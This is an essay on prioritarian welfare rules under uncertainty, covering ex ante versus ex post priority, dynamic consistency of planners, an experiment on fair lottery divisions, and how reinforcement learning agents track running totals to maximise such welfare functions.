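*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the usual statement of the principle is incomplete, because a person's expectation can depend on how one picks the person out. Janet expects 450 from the uncertain policy, but "the person who will lose the toss" expects 0, and that person may be Janet. If a policy has to be better for people under every such description, the uncertain policy isn't better for everyone.

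These defences lose their force when only one person is involved or when everyone wins and loses together. A planner with full information would choose Alice's gamble if it was going to yield 1.6 and the certain 1 if it wasn't, so a planner without that information can't tell which option she would choose if she had it. And Alice will lose only if the coin goes against her.

### One person's possible futures

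McCarthy's objection to the ex post rule concerns this case. In a world with only one person, the rule implies that it is sometimes better for things to go worse for that person, even though nobody else's interests could explain the sacrifice. McCarthy finds this too implausible to accept and thinks that most supporters of the priority view should return to utilitarianism.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, reach a different conclusion by comparing choices for one person with choices for several. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's numerical version, Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal probability, and must have treatment before anyone knows which.

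| Treatment | Well-being if severe | Well-being if slight | Expectation | Ex post score (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.323 |
| For the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2.288 |

The ex post rule favours treating the severe impairment, although the other treatment gives Anandi higher expected well-being. The comparison case involves no uncertainty. Bernard has the severe impairment, Chimwala has the slight one, and each treatment would leave them at the same levels Anandi would reach with those impairments. The ex post rule's scores for the treatments double, but it ranks them the same way.

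Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the two cases should be decided differently. If Anandi is treated for the slight impairment and turns out to have the severe one, the person who chose for her can say that the choice maximised her expected well-being. If Chimwala is helped instead of Bernard, Bernard can be told only that someone already better off than he was received a larger benefit. So there is a stronger reason to help Bernard than to treat Anandi for the severe impairment. The ex post rule does not reflect this difference, whereas the ex ante rule favours treating Anandi for the slight impairment and helping Bernard rather than Chimwala.

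Wlodek Rabinowicz had already answered this kind of objection in 2002. On his view, priority weights apply when we evaluate a prospect morally, but not when we judge how good it is for the person who faces it. A gamble can therefore be better for Anandi but morally worse. In support, the Stanford Encyclopedia gives Nils Holtug's example of a child, Friedrich, who will receive the same benefit in either of two possible futures. It seems more urgent that he receive it in the future where he is badly off. That is plausible, but it does not show that Anandi should accept a smaller expected benefit when nobody else gains from it.

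Another reply is to confine the priority function to conflicts between people. The encyclopedia credits this proposal to Andrew Williams and to Adler and Holtug (2019), in *Prioritarianism*. Anandi would then get the treatment with the higher expectation. But if the other treatment would also do a stranger some trivial good, there would be a conflict between two people, the full ex post rule would apply, and Anandi would get the treatment that is worse for her. A defender of the restriction has to explain why such a small benefit should make so much difference. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, instead proposes a mixed principle that gives weight to expected as well as actual benefits, and so concedes part of the objection.

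Agmon and Hitchens (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, explain the difference between the two cases by appealing to autonomy. Prioritarians can value things besides well-being, such as autonomy. When only one person's future is at stake, respecting her autonomy means choosing as she would, and she would probably want the higher expected well-being. But no single person's wishes can settle a conflict between Bernard and Chimwala.

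Otsuka and Voorhoeve had tried to block this reply by supposing that the person is a child too young to have informed preferences and that a stranger chooses for her. Agmon and Hitchens answer that the stranger can then measure her well-being only by a list of things that are good for everyone, whatever they want or enjoy. Many prioritarians reject that account of well-being. The objection also needs either a narrow limit on how cautious a rational person may be or very steep priority weights. So Agmon and Hitchens think it threatens only some prioritarians. A learning agent that has reward numbers but no information about people's wishes is in much the same position as the stranger, and the appeal to autonomy is little help to it.

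*In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) offers a more limited defence, arguing that although prioritarianism may disregard the unity of an individual's life, this doesn't straightforwardly count against it as a view about distributive justice. That seems right for a theory that only divides goods among people. But an ESR agent applies its welfare function to every choice it makes, including those that affect only one person.

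### Less for everyone, and less equally

*A New Counterexample to Prioritarianism* (Ord 2015) describes a case in which the ex post rule lowers everyone's expectations and also creates inequality. *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?* (Alexandrie 2023) sets out the case as follows, with two people and a fair coin.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Expectations | Ex post score (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
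| Gamble | (4, 4) | (100, 100) | (52, 52) | 12 |
| Sure option | (36, 49) | (36, 49) | (36, 49) | 13 |

The sure option scores higher, though it cuts the expected total from 104 to 85 and leaves the two people unequal, when the gamble was certain to leave them equal. The case also works with priority functions other than the square root. If f is the base-2 logarithm, Ord replaces 4, 36, 49 and 100 with 1, 4, 8 and 16. For any other priority function, giving the two people slightly different sure amounts just below the gamble's expectation is enough.

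Alexandrie reports that Adler and Holtug reply that prioritarians place no weight on inequality as such, so they have no reason to find this worse than an ordinary violation of ex ante Pareto. Alexandrie thinks this reply dismisses the objection too quickly. Utilitarians prefer giving one person slightly more than 2 and another 0 to giving each person 1, and they can't answer the objection to that preference just by saying they don't care about distribution. Ord adds that many prioritarians were drawn to the view by a preference for equal distributions.

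Alexandrie's better answer is that accepting prioritarianism for outcomes that are certain and expected utility theory for society doesn't commit anyone to the ex post rule. A planner can apply any strictly increasing function to the prioritarian sum before taking the expectation. This preserves the order of outcomes but may change the ranking of gambles. One such function turns each outcome into its equally distributed equivalent, the level that would be just as good if everyone had it. When the prioritarian sum uses square roots, this means averaging them and squaring the result, as in the power mean that Dütting and colleagues use. The gamble in Ord's case then scores 52 and the sure option 42.25.

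In the ex post rule, the curvature of the priority function produces aversion to both inequality and risk. The extra step, squaring the average, removes the aversion to risks that everyone shares equally but keeps the aversion to inequality. This version favours Alice's gamble but still ranks 400 each for Janet and John above the toss, by 400 to 225. It departs from expectations where someone may lose out to someone else, which is where Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument is strongest.

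Fleurbaey defended this approach in *Assessing risky social situations* (2010). In *Ex-post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism* (2023), Adler, Bossert and colleagues explain that he weakened ex ante Pareto so that it applies only when everyone faces the same risk. With this weaker principle, he could keep expected utility theory for society and still care about inequality.

The drawback is that people unaffected by a choice can change which option ranks higher. Suppose Bob will have the same level of well-being whatever Alice does. If Bob is at 1, Alice's gamble has a higher equally distributed equivalent than her getting 1 for certain, by 1.006 to 1. If Bob is at 4, the certain option is higher, by 2.250 to 2.249. The ranking switches when Bob is at about 3.2. It's hard to see why Alice's gamble should become a bad idea because Bob is doing well.

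Adler and colleagues make this kind of independence their central axiom. They require that the ranking of two prospects not depend on people who face the same well-being in every state under both. If it did, they point out, a policy choice today might depend on how well off Cleopatra was. The axiom yields the ex post rule when combined with expected utility theory for society and standard conditions on riskless outcomes. A planner who wants expected utility theory and priority must therefore choose between ignoring unaffected people and respecting everyone's expectations when they all face the same risk. McCarthy regards ignoring unaffected people as essential to prioritarianism, but Alexandrie doesn't.

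### Whose attitude to risk is in the numbers?

So far, a prospect with higher expected well-being has counted as better for the person who faces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this assumption Bernoulli, and it can fail on a natural measure of well-being. On such a measure, gaining 0.5 and losing 0.5 may be changes of equal size, while an even chance of either is bad for Alice because losses matter more to her. If the value of a gamble for her is the expected square root of her well-being, a certain 1 is better for her than the gamble between 1.6 and 0.5. The ex post rule with the square root also ranks the certain 1 higher. A plain sum of well-being favours the gamble, so the utilitarian, not the prioritarian, now violates ex ante Pareto.

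The ex ante rule has the same problem in this case, since it also uses Alice's expected well-being of 1.05. To satisfy ex ante Pareto, it would have to replace her expected well-being with a measure of how good the whole gamble is for her.

The encyclopedia states the general result that the ex post rule satisfies ex ante Pareto, State Dominance and expected utility theory for society if the curve that describes people's own good under risk is the same as the priority function f. If the two curves differ, both the ex post rule and the plain sum of well-being violate ex ante Pareto. A perfect match is a demanding condition because people differ in their attitudes to risk, and a single f cannot match all of them.

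McCarthy and Broome both object that, with such a match, the ex post rule is not a real alternative to utilitarianism, since it just adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Prioritarians reply that a measure of well-being should be plausible in its own right, not adjusted to turn a moral theory into a sum. This answers the objection, but by Harsanyi's theorem the ex post rule can still satisfy ex ante Pareto only where it could be redescribed as utilitarian. Where its priority function implies more risk aversion than people themselves have, the rule again favours some choices that give everyone worse prospects.

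Greaves doubts that there is a fact about which measure of well-being is right. In her view, utilitarians who wrote before modern decision theory used "well-being" in a way that didn't settle on one scale, so much of the dispute over Harsanyi is about words. But the question of what the priority function applies to is still substantive. In *Antiprioritarianism*, Greaves (2015) distinguishes priority based on an independent quantity of well-being from priority based on von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, and argues that the intuition in favour of the worse off does not support the second.

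In reinforcement learning the difference depends on how the designer arrived at the rewards. Suppose the designer inferred the numbers 1.6, 1 and 0.5 from Alice's choices between gambles. These numbers already reflect any caution she has, and she would take the gamble. An agent that maximises ESR with the square root will turn it down on her behalf, in effect treating her as more cautious than she is. If the rewards count something physical, such as meals, the curve in the welfare function may reflect that a tenth meal does a person less good than a first, that Alice dislikes risk, that people who have little deserve moral priority, or any combination of these. We can't tell from the score how much each contributes.

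A designer can partly check for this by testing the agent in an environment with only one person. If the agent declines gambles that the person would accept with the same information, then either the rewards misstate what is good for her or the agent gives priority to the worse of her possible futures.

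## Does priority by expected outcomes give the same advice after the coin has landed?

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) also uses the mother of Abigail and Benjamin. Here she has one indivisible treat and would rather toss a coin than choose between them. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then argues that his mother should toss again, because she preferred a toss to giving either child the treat outright.

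The ex ante rule supports Benjamin if his mother applies it afresh. With the square root, giving Abigail the treat scores 1 and tossing again scores 1.414, as in the choice between Ann and Bob. These scores are the same after every toss, so an agent that replans at each step never hands over the treat, and neither child gets it.

A rule is dynamically consistent if the plan it ranks first at the start still ranks first at each later step. As Adler and Sanchirico explain, a plan can include an instruction for each thing the planner might learn, so reacting to news by following such an instruction is not a change of plan. An inconsistent planner drops the instruction even though the situation she foresaw has arrived and her preferences over outcomes are the same.

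The formula shows why the ex ante rule fails the condition. Suppose a fair coin is about to land, and person i can expect aᵢ after heads and bᵢ after tails. Before the toss, the ex ante score is

Σᵢ f(½aᵢ + ½bᵢ).

Because f is concave, an extra unit of aᵢ adds less to this score when bᵢ is high. So if Benjamin will get the treat on tails, that is a reason to give it to Abigail on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, the score is just Σᵢ f(aᵢ), and that reason no longer applies. The ex post score, by contrast, is half the score of the heads branch plus half the score of the tails branch. The best plan therefore consists of the best choice in each branch, and those choices are still best after the coin lands. The economist Peter Hammond, whom Adler and Sanchirico cite, favoured the ex post approach for this reason.

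The timing of a welfare judgement can therefore change what a society chooses. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proves two theorems about rules that select one allocation of utility from each set of feasible allocations. The first shows that a rule must be utilitarian if it is Pareto optimal and linear. Linearity means, roughly, that people can expect the same utility whether the planner applies the rule before or after the uncertainty resolves. A rule that sums a strictly concave function of expectations is not utilitarian, so timing must affect some of its choices. The second theorem replaces linearity with a weaker condition, concavity, which allows early planning to raise people's expected utility but not to lower anyone's. Only utilitarian and egalitarian rules satisfy concavity, Pareto optimality and the independence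 of irrelevant alternatives (removing options the rule would not have selected leaves its selection unchanged).

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute planners

Decision theorists distinguish several ways an agent with inconsistent preferences can plan. A naive planner always starts on the plan that looks best at the moment, without asking whether she will finish it. A sophisticated planner predicts her later choices and treats them as fixed when choosing now. A resolute planner picks the best plan at the start and keeps to it, even if a fresh evaluation would favour something else. Bradley and Stefánsson use the same distinction in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, but call the naive planner myopic.

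Adler and Sanchirico describe a planner who has 100 units of well-being that must all go to one of two people, and who has tossed a coin to choose between them. She can give the units to the winner, or give up one unit to toss again, as often as she likes. Their welfare function is the total minus half the difference between the two people's well-being. If the planner applies it to each person's expected well-being, she keeps tossing until only 2 units are left.

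The square root gives the same stopping point. With x units left, stopping scores √x and one more toss scores √(2(x − 1)), which is higher when x is above 2. This planner is naive because she evaluates each toss as if it were the last.

A sophisticated planner works backwards. With 2 units left, another toss gains nothing, so she will stop. With 3 left, she will toss once, leaving 2. With 4 left, she foresees that if she tosses, she will go on until 2 remain. Each person would then expect 1, for a score of 2, which is no better than handing over all 4 now, so she stops. The same reasoning gives stopping points at 8, 16, 32 and 64. Starting with 100, she tosses until 64 units remain.

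| Planner | Units the final winner receives | Units spent on tossing again |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2 | 98 |
| Sophisticated | 64 | 36 |
| Resolute | 100 | 0 |

Because the sophisticated planner foresees exactly what she will do, she saves most of the good, but she still wastes 36 units.

A planner might do better by committing herself in advance to the coin's result. The agent that has an hour to help Ann or Bob can also divide the hour so that each gets 0.4. If it tosses a coin that favours Ann and cannot toss again, helping Ann scores 1 and dividing the hour scores 1.265, so it divides the hour. Before the toss, however, it ranks sticking to the coin's result (1.414) above dividing the hour (1.265). It would therefore accept a device that forced it to obey the coin, even if the device cut the winner's benefit from 1 to 0.81. Adler and Sanchirico point out that a planner who commits herself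 in this way will regret it as soon as she sees the result.

A learning agent resembles the resolute planner if it computes a policy once for the whole run and then follows it. It resembles the naive planner if it recomputes its policy from the current state at every step. (Algorithms that plan one step at a time fail to maximise SER for the same reason.)

### Worse expectations for everyone, one choice at a time

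The ex ante rule satisfies ex ante Pareto in any single choice, but Gustafsson shows that it can lower everyone's expected well-being over a sequence of choices.

In his case, a fair coin determines which of two choices an agent will face. With numbers that fit his construction, the agent can always leave Alice and Bob at 1 each. After heads, it can instead switch to 1.6 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob. After tails, it can switch to 0.5 for Alice and 1.6 for Bob. With the square root, staying scores 2 in either branch and switching scores 1.972, so the ex ante rule stays both times. From the start, the possible plans look like this:

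| Plan | Alice's expectation | Bob's expectation | Ex ante score at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switch | 1 | 1 | 2.000 |
| Switch after heads only | 1.3 | 0.75 | 2.006 |
| Switch after tails only | 0.75 | 1.3 | 2.006 |
| Always switch | 1.05 | 1.05 | 2.049 |

By following the rule at each choice, the agent carries out the plan that ranked last under the same rule. Everyone expects 1 when they could have expected 1.05. Every priority function has a case like this, by Gustafsson's argument about Alice's one-person gamble.

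The loss can be much larger. Suppose that switching would give 3.9 to one person and nothing to the other. Staying would still score higher in each branch, by 2 to 1.975, but always switching would have given each person an expectation of 1.95, nearly twice as much as staying would.

By the time the agent chooses, the coin has landed and each option has a certain result, so the ex post rule also recommends staying, as does the version with equally distributed equivalents that Fleurbaey defended. The same is true of any prioritarian rule that evaluates a choice as though the rest of the decision tree did not exist, a condition Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. Foresight does not help. A naive agent plans to switch and then stays, while a sophisticated agent knows from the start that it will stay.

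The problem is more awkward for the ex ante rule than for the ex post rule. People usually adopt the ex ante rule because they think expected outcomes determine which choice is right, a claim ex post prioritarians already deny.

One could object that always switching was never a real possibility, because the agent was going to stay when the time came. Gustafsson answers that the agent stays only because of the rule it follows, and the rule is what we are assessing. He adds that people can apparently intend to do what they know they won't do, though such an intention may be irrational.

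The agent could avoid the loss by not looking at the coin. If it had to decide whether to switch before learning which branch it was in, switching would score 2.049 and staying would score 2. Bradley and Stefánsson describe a similar aversion to information in people who use a coin to be fair. Such people should settle who gets what on heads and on tails before they learn how the coin has landed. Bradley and Stefánsson do not consider this aversion irrational, since the information would only hinder the aim of evening out chances. Their argument is convincing when the good is indivisible and both results are equally good. But in Gustafsson's case, the agent would learn from the coin who would end up at 0.5 if it switched, and a prioritarian would ordinarily want to know that.

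### Keeping to the plan

Resolute choice removes the inconsistency. A resolute agent lists the strategies available at the start, works out the probabilities of the outcomes under each, chooses the best of these prospects, and follows the corresponding strategy throughout (Wakker 1997, *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*). In Gustafsson's case, a resolute ex ante agent switches whichever way the coin lands, and both people get the higher expectation.

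It also lets the mother answer Benjamin. In Wakker's version, she announces before the toss that Abigail will get the treat on heads and Benjamin on tails. The next table compares her options after heads, first counting only the chances that remain and then counting the chances from before the toss.

| Option after heads | Remaining chances (Abigail, Benjamin) | Score | Chances from before the toss | Score |
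|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the treat to Abigail | (1, 0) | 1 | (½, ½) | 1.414 |
| Toss again | (½, ½) | 1.414 | (¼, ¾) | 1.366 |
| Give the treat to Benjamin | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |

A second toss is unfair to Abigail if we count each child's chances from before the first toss. Benjamin would have had the treat on tails, and a second toss after heads gives him another even chance, so his overall chance is three-quarters. Bradley and Stefánsson give the same reason for not tossing again.

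The last two columns depend on what the mother would have done on tails. If she would have given Abigail the treat on tails, she should now give it to Benjamin. Wakker counts this dependence as a drawback of resolute choice, because a decision today can depend on everything that might have happened but didn't. Machina suggests that the agent may ignore events from long ago if their effect on a distant future has faded.

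One of Gustafsson's two objections to a resolute version of the ex ante rule is that the starting point is arbitrary. The first node in a decision tree is just where somebody began to draw it, and a larger tree would begin earlier. Letting each agent calculate expectations from its own first choice does not help. If Alice chooses after heads and Bob chooses after tails, each will calculate from a point after the toss and stay, and both will again have had lower expectations than necessary. Calculating from the beginning of time would give everyone the same starting point, but many of us might never have existed, and it is doubtful whether a person who never exists has any level of well-being to average.

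In reinforcement learning, the first step of a run supplies a starting point, but the designer still chooses when the run begins. Suppose two agents face the same people and the same options after heads. The agent whose run began before the toss will switch, but the agent whose run began afterwards will stay.

Gustafsson's other objection is that, after heads, the resolute agent lowers Bob from 1 to 0.5 in order to raise Alice from 1 to 1.6. No uncertainty remains, and the agent knows that Bob will be the worse off of the two. Alice's gain could exceed Bob's loss by an arbitrarily small amount. The priority view seems to require the agent not to make this switch. A resolute prioritarian can reply that priority applies only to expectations at the start, but it is hard to see why those expectations should still count once everyone knows how the coin landed.

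Those who defend past chances hold that these chances still matter once the uncertainty is over. For Machina, a risk that someone has borne is gone, like something consumed, but it can still affect what should happen next. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) retells the story with the mother saying to Benjamin, "sorry kid, you had your chance." Adler and Sanchirico, following Broome, agree that a second toss is no fairer than the first, because a fair procedure has to end somewhere. They take this as another sign that equal expectations are a poor guide to fairness.

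Bradley and Stefánsson develop the defence with a three-person case. A planner can give a good to Robbie, who would get 1 from it, or toss a coin between two other people, in which case the winner would get 0.9. Under the ex ante rule with the square root, tossing scores 1.342 and giving the good to Robbie scores 1. After the toss, giving the winner 0.9 scores only 0.949, so a naive planner takes the good back and gives it to Robbie. A sophisticated planner foresees this and never tosses. Bradley and Stefánsson think this is too pessimistic, because people often use coins to treat each other fairly. If a chance is worth having in itself, both people in the toss have already benefited, including the loser, and taking the good back would destroy that benefit. A planner who understands this has a reason to keep to the plan after the toss, so she can be both sophisticated and resolute.

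This reply changes what counts as an outcome. If an outcome records only who gets the good, the planner is letting the past influence her choice. She can choose by outcomes alone if they also record what chances people had, but then the outcomes in the original one-step choice must record people's chances too. For a learning agent, recording chances this way would mean including past chances in both the state and the reward. The ex ante rule by itself gives past chances no weight, because it values expected well-being, and a past chance of getting the good adds nothing to the well-being of someone who didn't get it.

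The defence works much better for the treat than for Gustafsson's case. Abigail and Benjamin have equal claims, and the outcome is equally good whichever of them has the treat, so the mother loses nothing by keeping to her plan. In Gustafsson's case, Bob loses half of what he has and gets in return only the chance he had of winning before the coin landed. Someone who values chances very highly could accept that, but the case for the ex ante rule rested on a different view, that well-being matters more to those who can expect less of it.

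*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) defends non-separable preferences more generally. It argues that arguments from dynamic choice cannot show an agent to be irrational if her attitudes to uncertain prospects give those prospects value in their own right. This may defend a planner who values chances against the charge of irrationality, but it does not give her a reason to favour Alice over Bob.

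One can also be resolute without appealing to past chances. Adler and Sanchirico note that the philosophers John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon use a hypothetical agreement to choose moral rules at a single moment, and people then apply those rules over time. Because nobody renegotiates the agreement, this can avoid the inconsistency. A designer who chooses a policy before deployment and then leaves it alone is in a similar position. She still has to explain to Bob why the policy should bind the agent now, but she can at least say that everyone, including Bob, had better prospects under it.

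### What people do once they know the colour

Andreoni and colleagues tested how people handle this tension. In a laboratory at the University of California, San Diego, 702 subjects divided lottery tickets between pairs of poor families in Kenya. Each lottery had 20 tickets, and the family with the winning ticket received $10 through the charity GiveDirectly. A computer had already assigned ten tickets, usually unevenly, and the subject divided the other ten. Subjects saw photographs of a group of possible recipients but did not know which were family A and family B, so they had no reason to favour either.

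Suppose the computer gives eight tickets to A and two to B. A subject can bring both families to ten by giving two of her own tickets to A and eight to B. She then learns that the winning ticket is one of hers. The computer's tickets can no longer win, so B now has an 80 per cent chance. If she may revise her division, she can equalize the chances by giving each family five tickets. But considered from the start, her original division followed by this revision gives A a 65 per cent chance of winning, with 40 per cent from the computer's tickets and 25 per cent from hers.

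The experimenters call the two–eight division "ex ante fair" and the five–five division "ex post fair". Both labels refer to chances, calculated at different times. The ex post rule always ranks every division equally, because one family will get $10 and the other nothing however the subject divides her tickets. A naive planner who follows the ex ante rule would start with two–eight and change to five–five.

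This was also the most common behaviour. Across the four main versions, with 239 subjects, 44.3 per cent of the pairs of choices went from the ex ante fair division to the even split. In another 17.2 per cent, the subject chose the ex ante fair division and kept it, as a resolute planner would. Earlier experience with both kinds of decision did not make the reversals less common. In one version, subjects made all their initial decisions before learning anything about the winning tickets. When the experimenters unexpectedly let them revise their choices, they changed 68.3 per cent of them, mostly to an even split.

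In a separate version, subjects could enlarge the prize by giving all their tickets to the family they had treated less favourably. They refused 75 per cent of the time when the bonus was 10 cents and 47 per cent of the time when it was $5, so they were not just choosing at random among options they thought equally good.

Andreoni and colleagues consider two explanations of the reversals. Subjects might care about each family's overall chance but be tempted away from their own plan. Those who know they are prone to this should want to commit to the plan in advance. Alternatively, subjects might follow a simple rule of treating similar families equally whenever they act. They would then see no inconsistency in revising the plan, and would want to stay free to do so.

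To separate these explanations, the experimenters let 72 subjects make and revise four divisions, then let them choose whether to give up later revisions. Subjects chose commitment 40.6 per cent of the time and flexibility 30.2 per cent, and were otherwise indifferent. The overall preference for commitment seems to favour the first explanation, but most of the subjects who wanted commitment had little need for it. Those who had never revised chose it more than 65 per cent of the time, perhaps to avoid entering the same answer twice. Those who had moved from the ex ante fair division to the even split at both opportunities chose commitment only 17 per cent of the time and flexibility more than half the time. When subjects chose flexibility, they went on to revise 85.4 per cent of their divisions.

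In another test, 46 subjects gave instructions, before they learned anything about the winning ticket, for what to do if it turned out to be one of theirs. Someone who cares about overall chances should repeat her original division, because it already covers this possibility. Only 16 per cent of the instructions restored equal overall chances, while 57 per cent asked for an even split. The figures for surprise revisions were almost the same, at 15 and 53 per cent.

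Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a stable wish to apply a simple rule of equal treatment. Subjects' comments fit this reading, since none mentioned a tension between their two choices and several said they used the same reasoning both times. It is less clear whether they would stand by the rule if someone showed them its effect on the overall chances. Working out that effect requires combining two stages of a lottery, which people sometimes find hard. The subjects were also undergraduates with nothing of their own at stake, and few described themselves as strongly conservative.

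The results suggest that many people judge fairness by the chances that are still open when they act. If a designer asked people to approve a plan at the start of a run and again halfway through, they could give answers that no single plan satisfies. Andreoni and colleagues see the same difficulty in health insurance. It seems fair to give everyone the chance to buy cover at a fair price while they are healthy. But once some uninsured people fall ill, it seems fair to make cover affordable for them too, which weakens the reason to buy it early.

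The experiment does not show how people would judge Benjamin's request, because subjects revised their divisions before anyone had won, whereas Abigail had already won the toss. People may well think that a winner has a claim that a family with more tickets does not.

The experiment also cannot show which rule is right. Andreoni and colleagues set out to describe the ethical criteria people use, not to judge them. The strict preferences they found are evidence that people share Diamond's objection to being indifferent between a lottery and an outright award, but a common judgement can be mistaken. Because one family always received the whole prize, the experiment did not test how much priority a badly off person should get when helping her reduces the total. Participants also did not face the choice the agent faces after the coin lands in Gustafsson's case, between protecting Bob and keeping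 to a plan that had given both people better prospects.

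## Why does priority by realised outcomes need a record of what each person has received?

Under the ex post rule, the right choice is the same before and after a coin lands, and chances that people had and lost do not affect it. What they received does affect it, because f applies to each person's total, so the value of the next benefit depends on how much that person already has. An agent that follows the rule therefore has to know these totals, which may not be part of the state it observes.

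### The value of the next gift

If Ann has received R so far, a gift of r adds f(R + r) − f(R) to the ex post score. If f is the square root, a gift of 4 adds 2 when she has received nothing and about 0.83 when she has already received 4.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which maximises a plain sum of rewards, can ignore what it has already earned because those earnings add the same amount to every option. Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2018), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return*, explain why past rewards matter when a curved function is applied to the whole sum. In their example, a cook has to catch fish and gather wood before the evening, and grilling one fish takes two pieces of wood. With five steps left, a cook by the river should leave for the woods if she has two fish and keep fishing if she has none. A policy that depends only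 on the place and the time cannot make the right choice in both cases.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an even simpler example, which works well with two people. Ann or Bob first receives 4, with equal probability. The agent then gives 4 to one of them, but it observes the same state whoever received the first gift. Vamplew and Foale score each run by the smaller of the two totals. This score is 4 with a record of the first gift and averages 2 without one. The next table uses the square root instead.

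| Policy for the second gift | Final totals (Ann, Bob) | Ex post score | Ex ante score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to whoever missed the first | (4, 4) for certain | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a fair coin | (4, 4) in half of runs, otherwise (8, 0) or (0, 8) | 3.414 | 4 |
| Always give it to Ann | (8, 0) or (4, 4), each with probability ½ | 3.414 | 3.864 |

Only the first policy needs a record. Without one, the second gift goes to the right person half the time, whatever probabilities the agent uses, so the ex post score is always the average of 4 and √8. Under the ex ante rule, a fair toss does as well as a record, because each person expects 4 either way. But in half of runs the toss leaves someone with nothing. (Memory can still help an ex ante agent in other problems.)

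How much the agent loses without a record also depends on the welfare function. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) extends a similar example to n people. Chance gives 1 to one person, and the agent then gives 1 to everyone except a person of its choice. The paper measures welfare by the geometric mean, also known as Nash welfare, which is zero if anyone has nothing. An agent with a record scores 1, while an agent without one averages 1/n, or 0.1 for ten people. With a sum of square roots, an agent with a record scores 10 for ten people and an agent without one averages 9.47. The loss is smaller because a wrong guess leaves one person with 0 and another with 2, but the sum still counts the other eight, who have 1 each.

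An agent that knows the totals does not always choose the most equal gift. Kim and colleagues describe a choice between (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9), with the logarithm as f. If neither person has anything yet, (4, 4) is best. If the first person already has 2, (1, 9) is best, even though it leaves the two with 3 and 9, whereas (4, 4) would leave them with 6 and 4. Because the first person is no longer close to zero, giving her 1 instead of 4 lowers the score by less than it would if she had nothing.

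### Adding running totals to the state

The usual repair is to make the record part of the state. In the version by Kim and colleagues, it works as follows.

1. Add each person's running total and the time to the state. After each step, add that step's reward vector to the totals.
2. Write F(R) for the sum of f over the totals R. Replace the reward vector r with a single reward, F(R + r) − F(R), which is the change in the sum of f.
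3. Solve the new problem as an ordinary one, with a single reward and a state that contains everything the agent needs.

The new rewards add up to the ex post value of the run. If R₀ stands for the totals at the start and R_H for the totals at the end, the sum is

[F(R₁) − F(R₀)] + [F(R₂) − F(R₁)] + … + [F(R_H) − F(R_{H−1})] = F(R_H) − F(R₀).

The intermediate terms in the sum cancel, and F(R₀) is the same for all policies, so the policy with the highest expected sum also has the highest ex post score. In the two-gift example, the first gift adds 2 whoever gets it. The second adds 2 if it goes to the other person, for a total of 4, or 0.83 if it goes to the same person, for a total of 2.83.

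When the agent knows the transition probabilities, it can find the best policy by backward induction, which starts at the last step and works towards the first. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, prove that this is correct for any welfare function of the totals. Without discounting, their recursion is

V(s, R, 0) = F(R),

V(s, R, t) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, R + r(s, a), t − 1),

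where t is the number of steps left. The first line scores the final totals. The second chooses the action a that leads to the highest expected value one step later. The agent doesn't need to know the order in which people received things, because two histories with the same state, totals and time left have the same best continuation.

The agent does need to take into account how much time is left. Peng and colleagues describe a taxi robot that serves two neighbourhoods, A and B. A ride within a neighbourhood takes one step and earns 1 for that neighbourhood, while moving to the other takes one step and earns nothing. If the robot starts in A with three steps left, it can finish with totals for A and B of (3, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2). Adding the square roots of the two totals makes (1, 1) best, so the robot should serve one ride in A, move, and serve one in B. With one step left, it should stay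 in A whatever the totals are, since moving would earn nothing.

The recursion also shows why a deterministic policy is enough. At each step, the recursion takes the maximum over single actions. If the agent randomised between two actions, it would get a weighted average of their values, which can't be higher than the larger of the two.

An agent that lacks a record may do better by randomising. Suppose it has to give out two gifts, each worth 1, one after the other. Each can go to Ann or to one other person, and the agent can't tell the first occasion from the second. If it always favours Ann, the score is 1.41. If it tosses a coin each time, the average score is 1.71, because in half of the runs each person gets one gift. With a record, it could make sure each person got one and score 2. The coin helps here because it partly makes up for the missing record, not because it gives people fair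 chances.

A prioritarian who cares about people's lives as a whole should start the record at what each person already has. If the totals start at zero, the agent treats everyone as equally badly off at the beginning of the run. Suppose Ann begins with 9. A gift of 4 to her adds 0.61 to the sum of square roots, but an agent that starts her total at zero will count it as 2.

The cancellation also requires the designer to leave the new rewards undiscounted. If later benefits should count for less, the designer should discount them within each person's total, as Peng and colleagues do. A person who receives 4 late in the run then has a lower total than someone who received 4 early, and so has higher priority for the next gift.

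### When the agent can do without a record

The record is redundant if f is linear, or if the ordinary state already shows how much each person has.

Vamplew and Foale mention two further cases, in which the totals are the same whenever the agent reaches a given state. One is a fully deterministic environment, and the other is a task where all rewards arrive on the final step. The first needs a qualification, because the robot in the taxi example is in A with totals of (0, 0) at the start and (1, 0) one step later, even though nothing in the example is random. The robot should act differently each time, but a clock is enough to tell the two apart, so it can follow a fixed timetable without keeping a record.

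If the welfare function applies to each step separately, as in the third option that Mertens and colleagues describe, there is no total to track. In their example of a car that hits things, the risk of injury rises steeply with the force of a collision, but many light bumps don't add up to a heavy crash. In their roster of employees who work with toxic substances, a limit on each day's dose also needs no record of earlier days, but a limit on the month's dose does.

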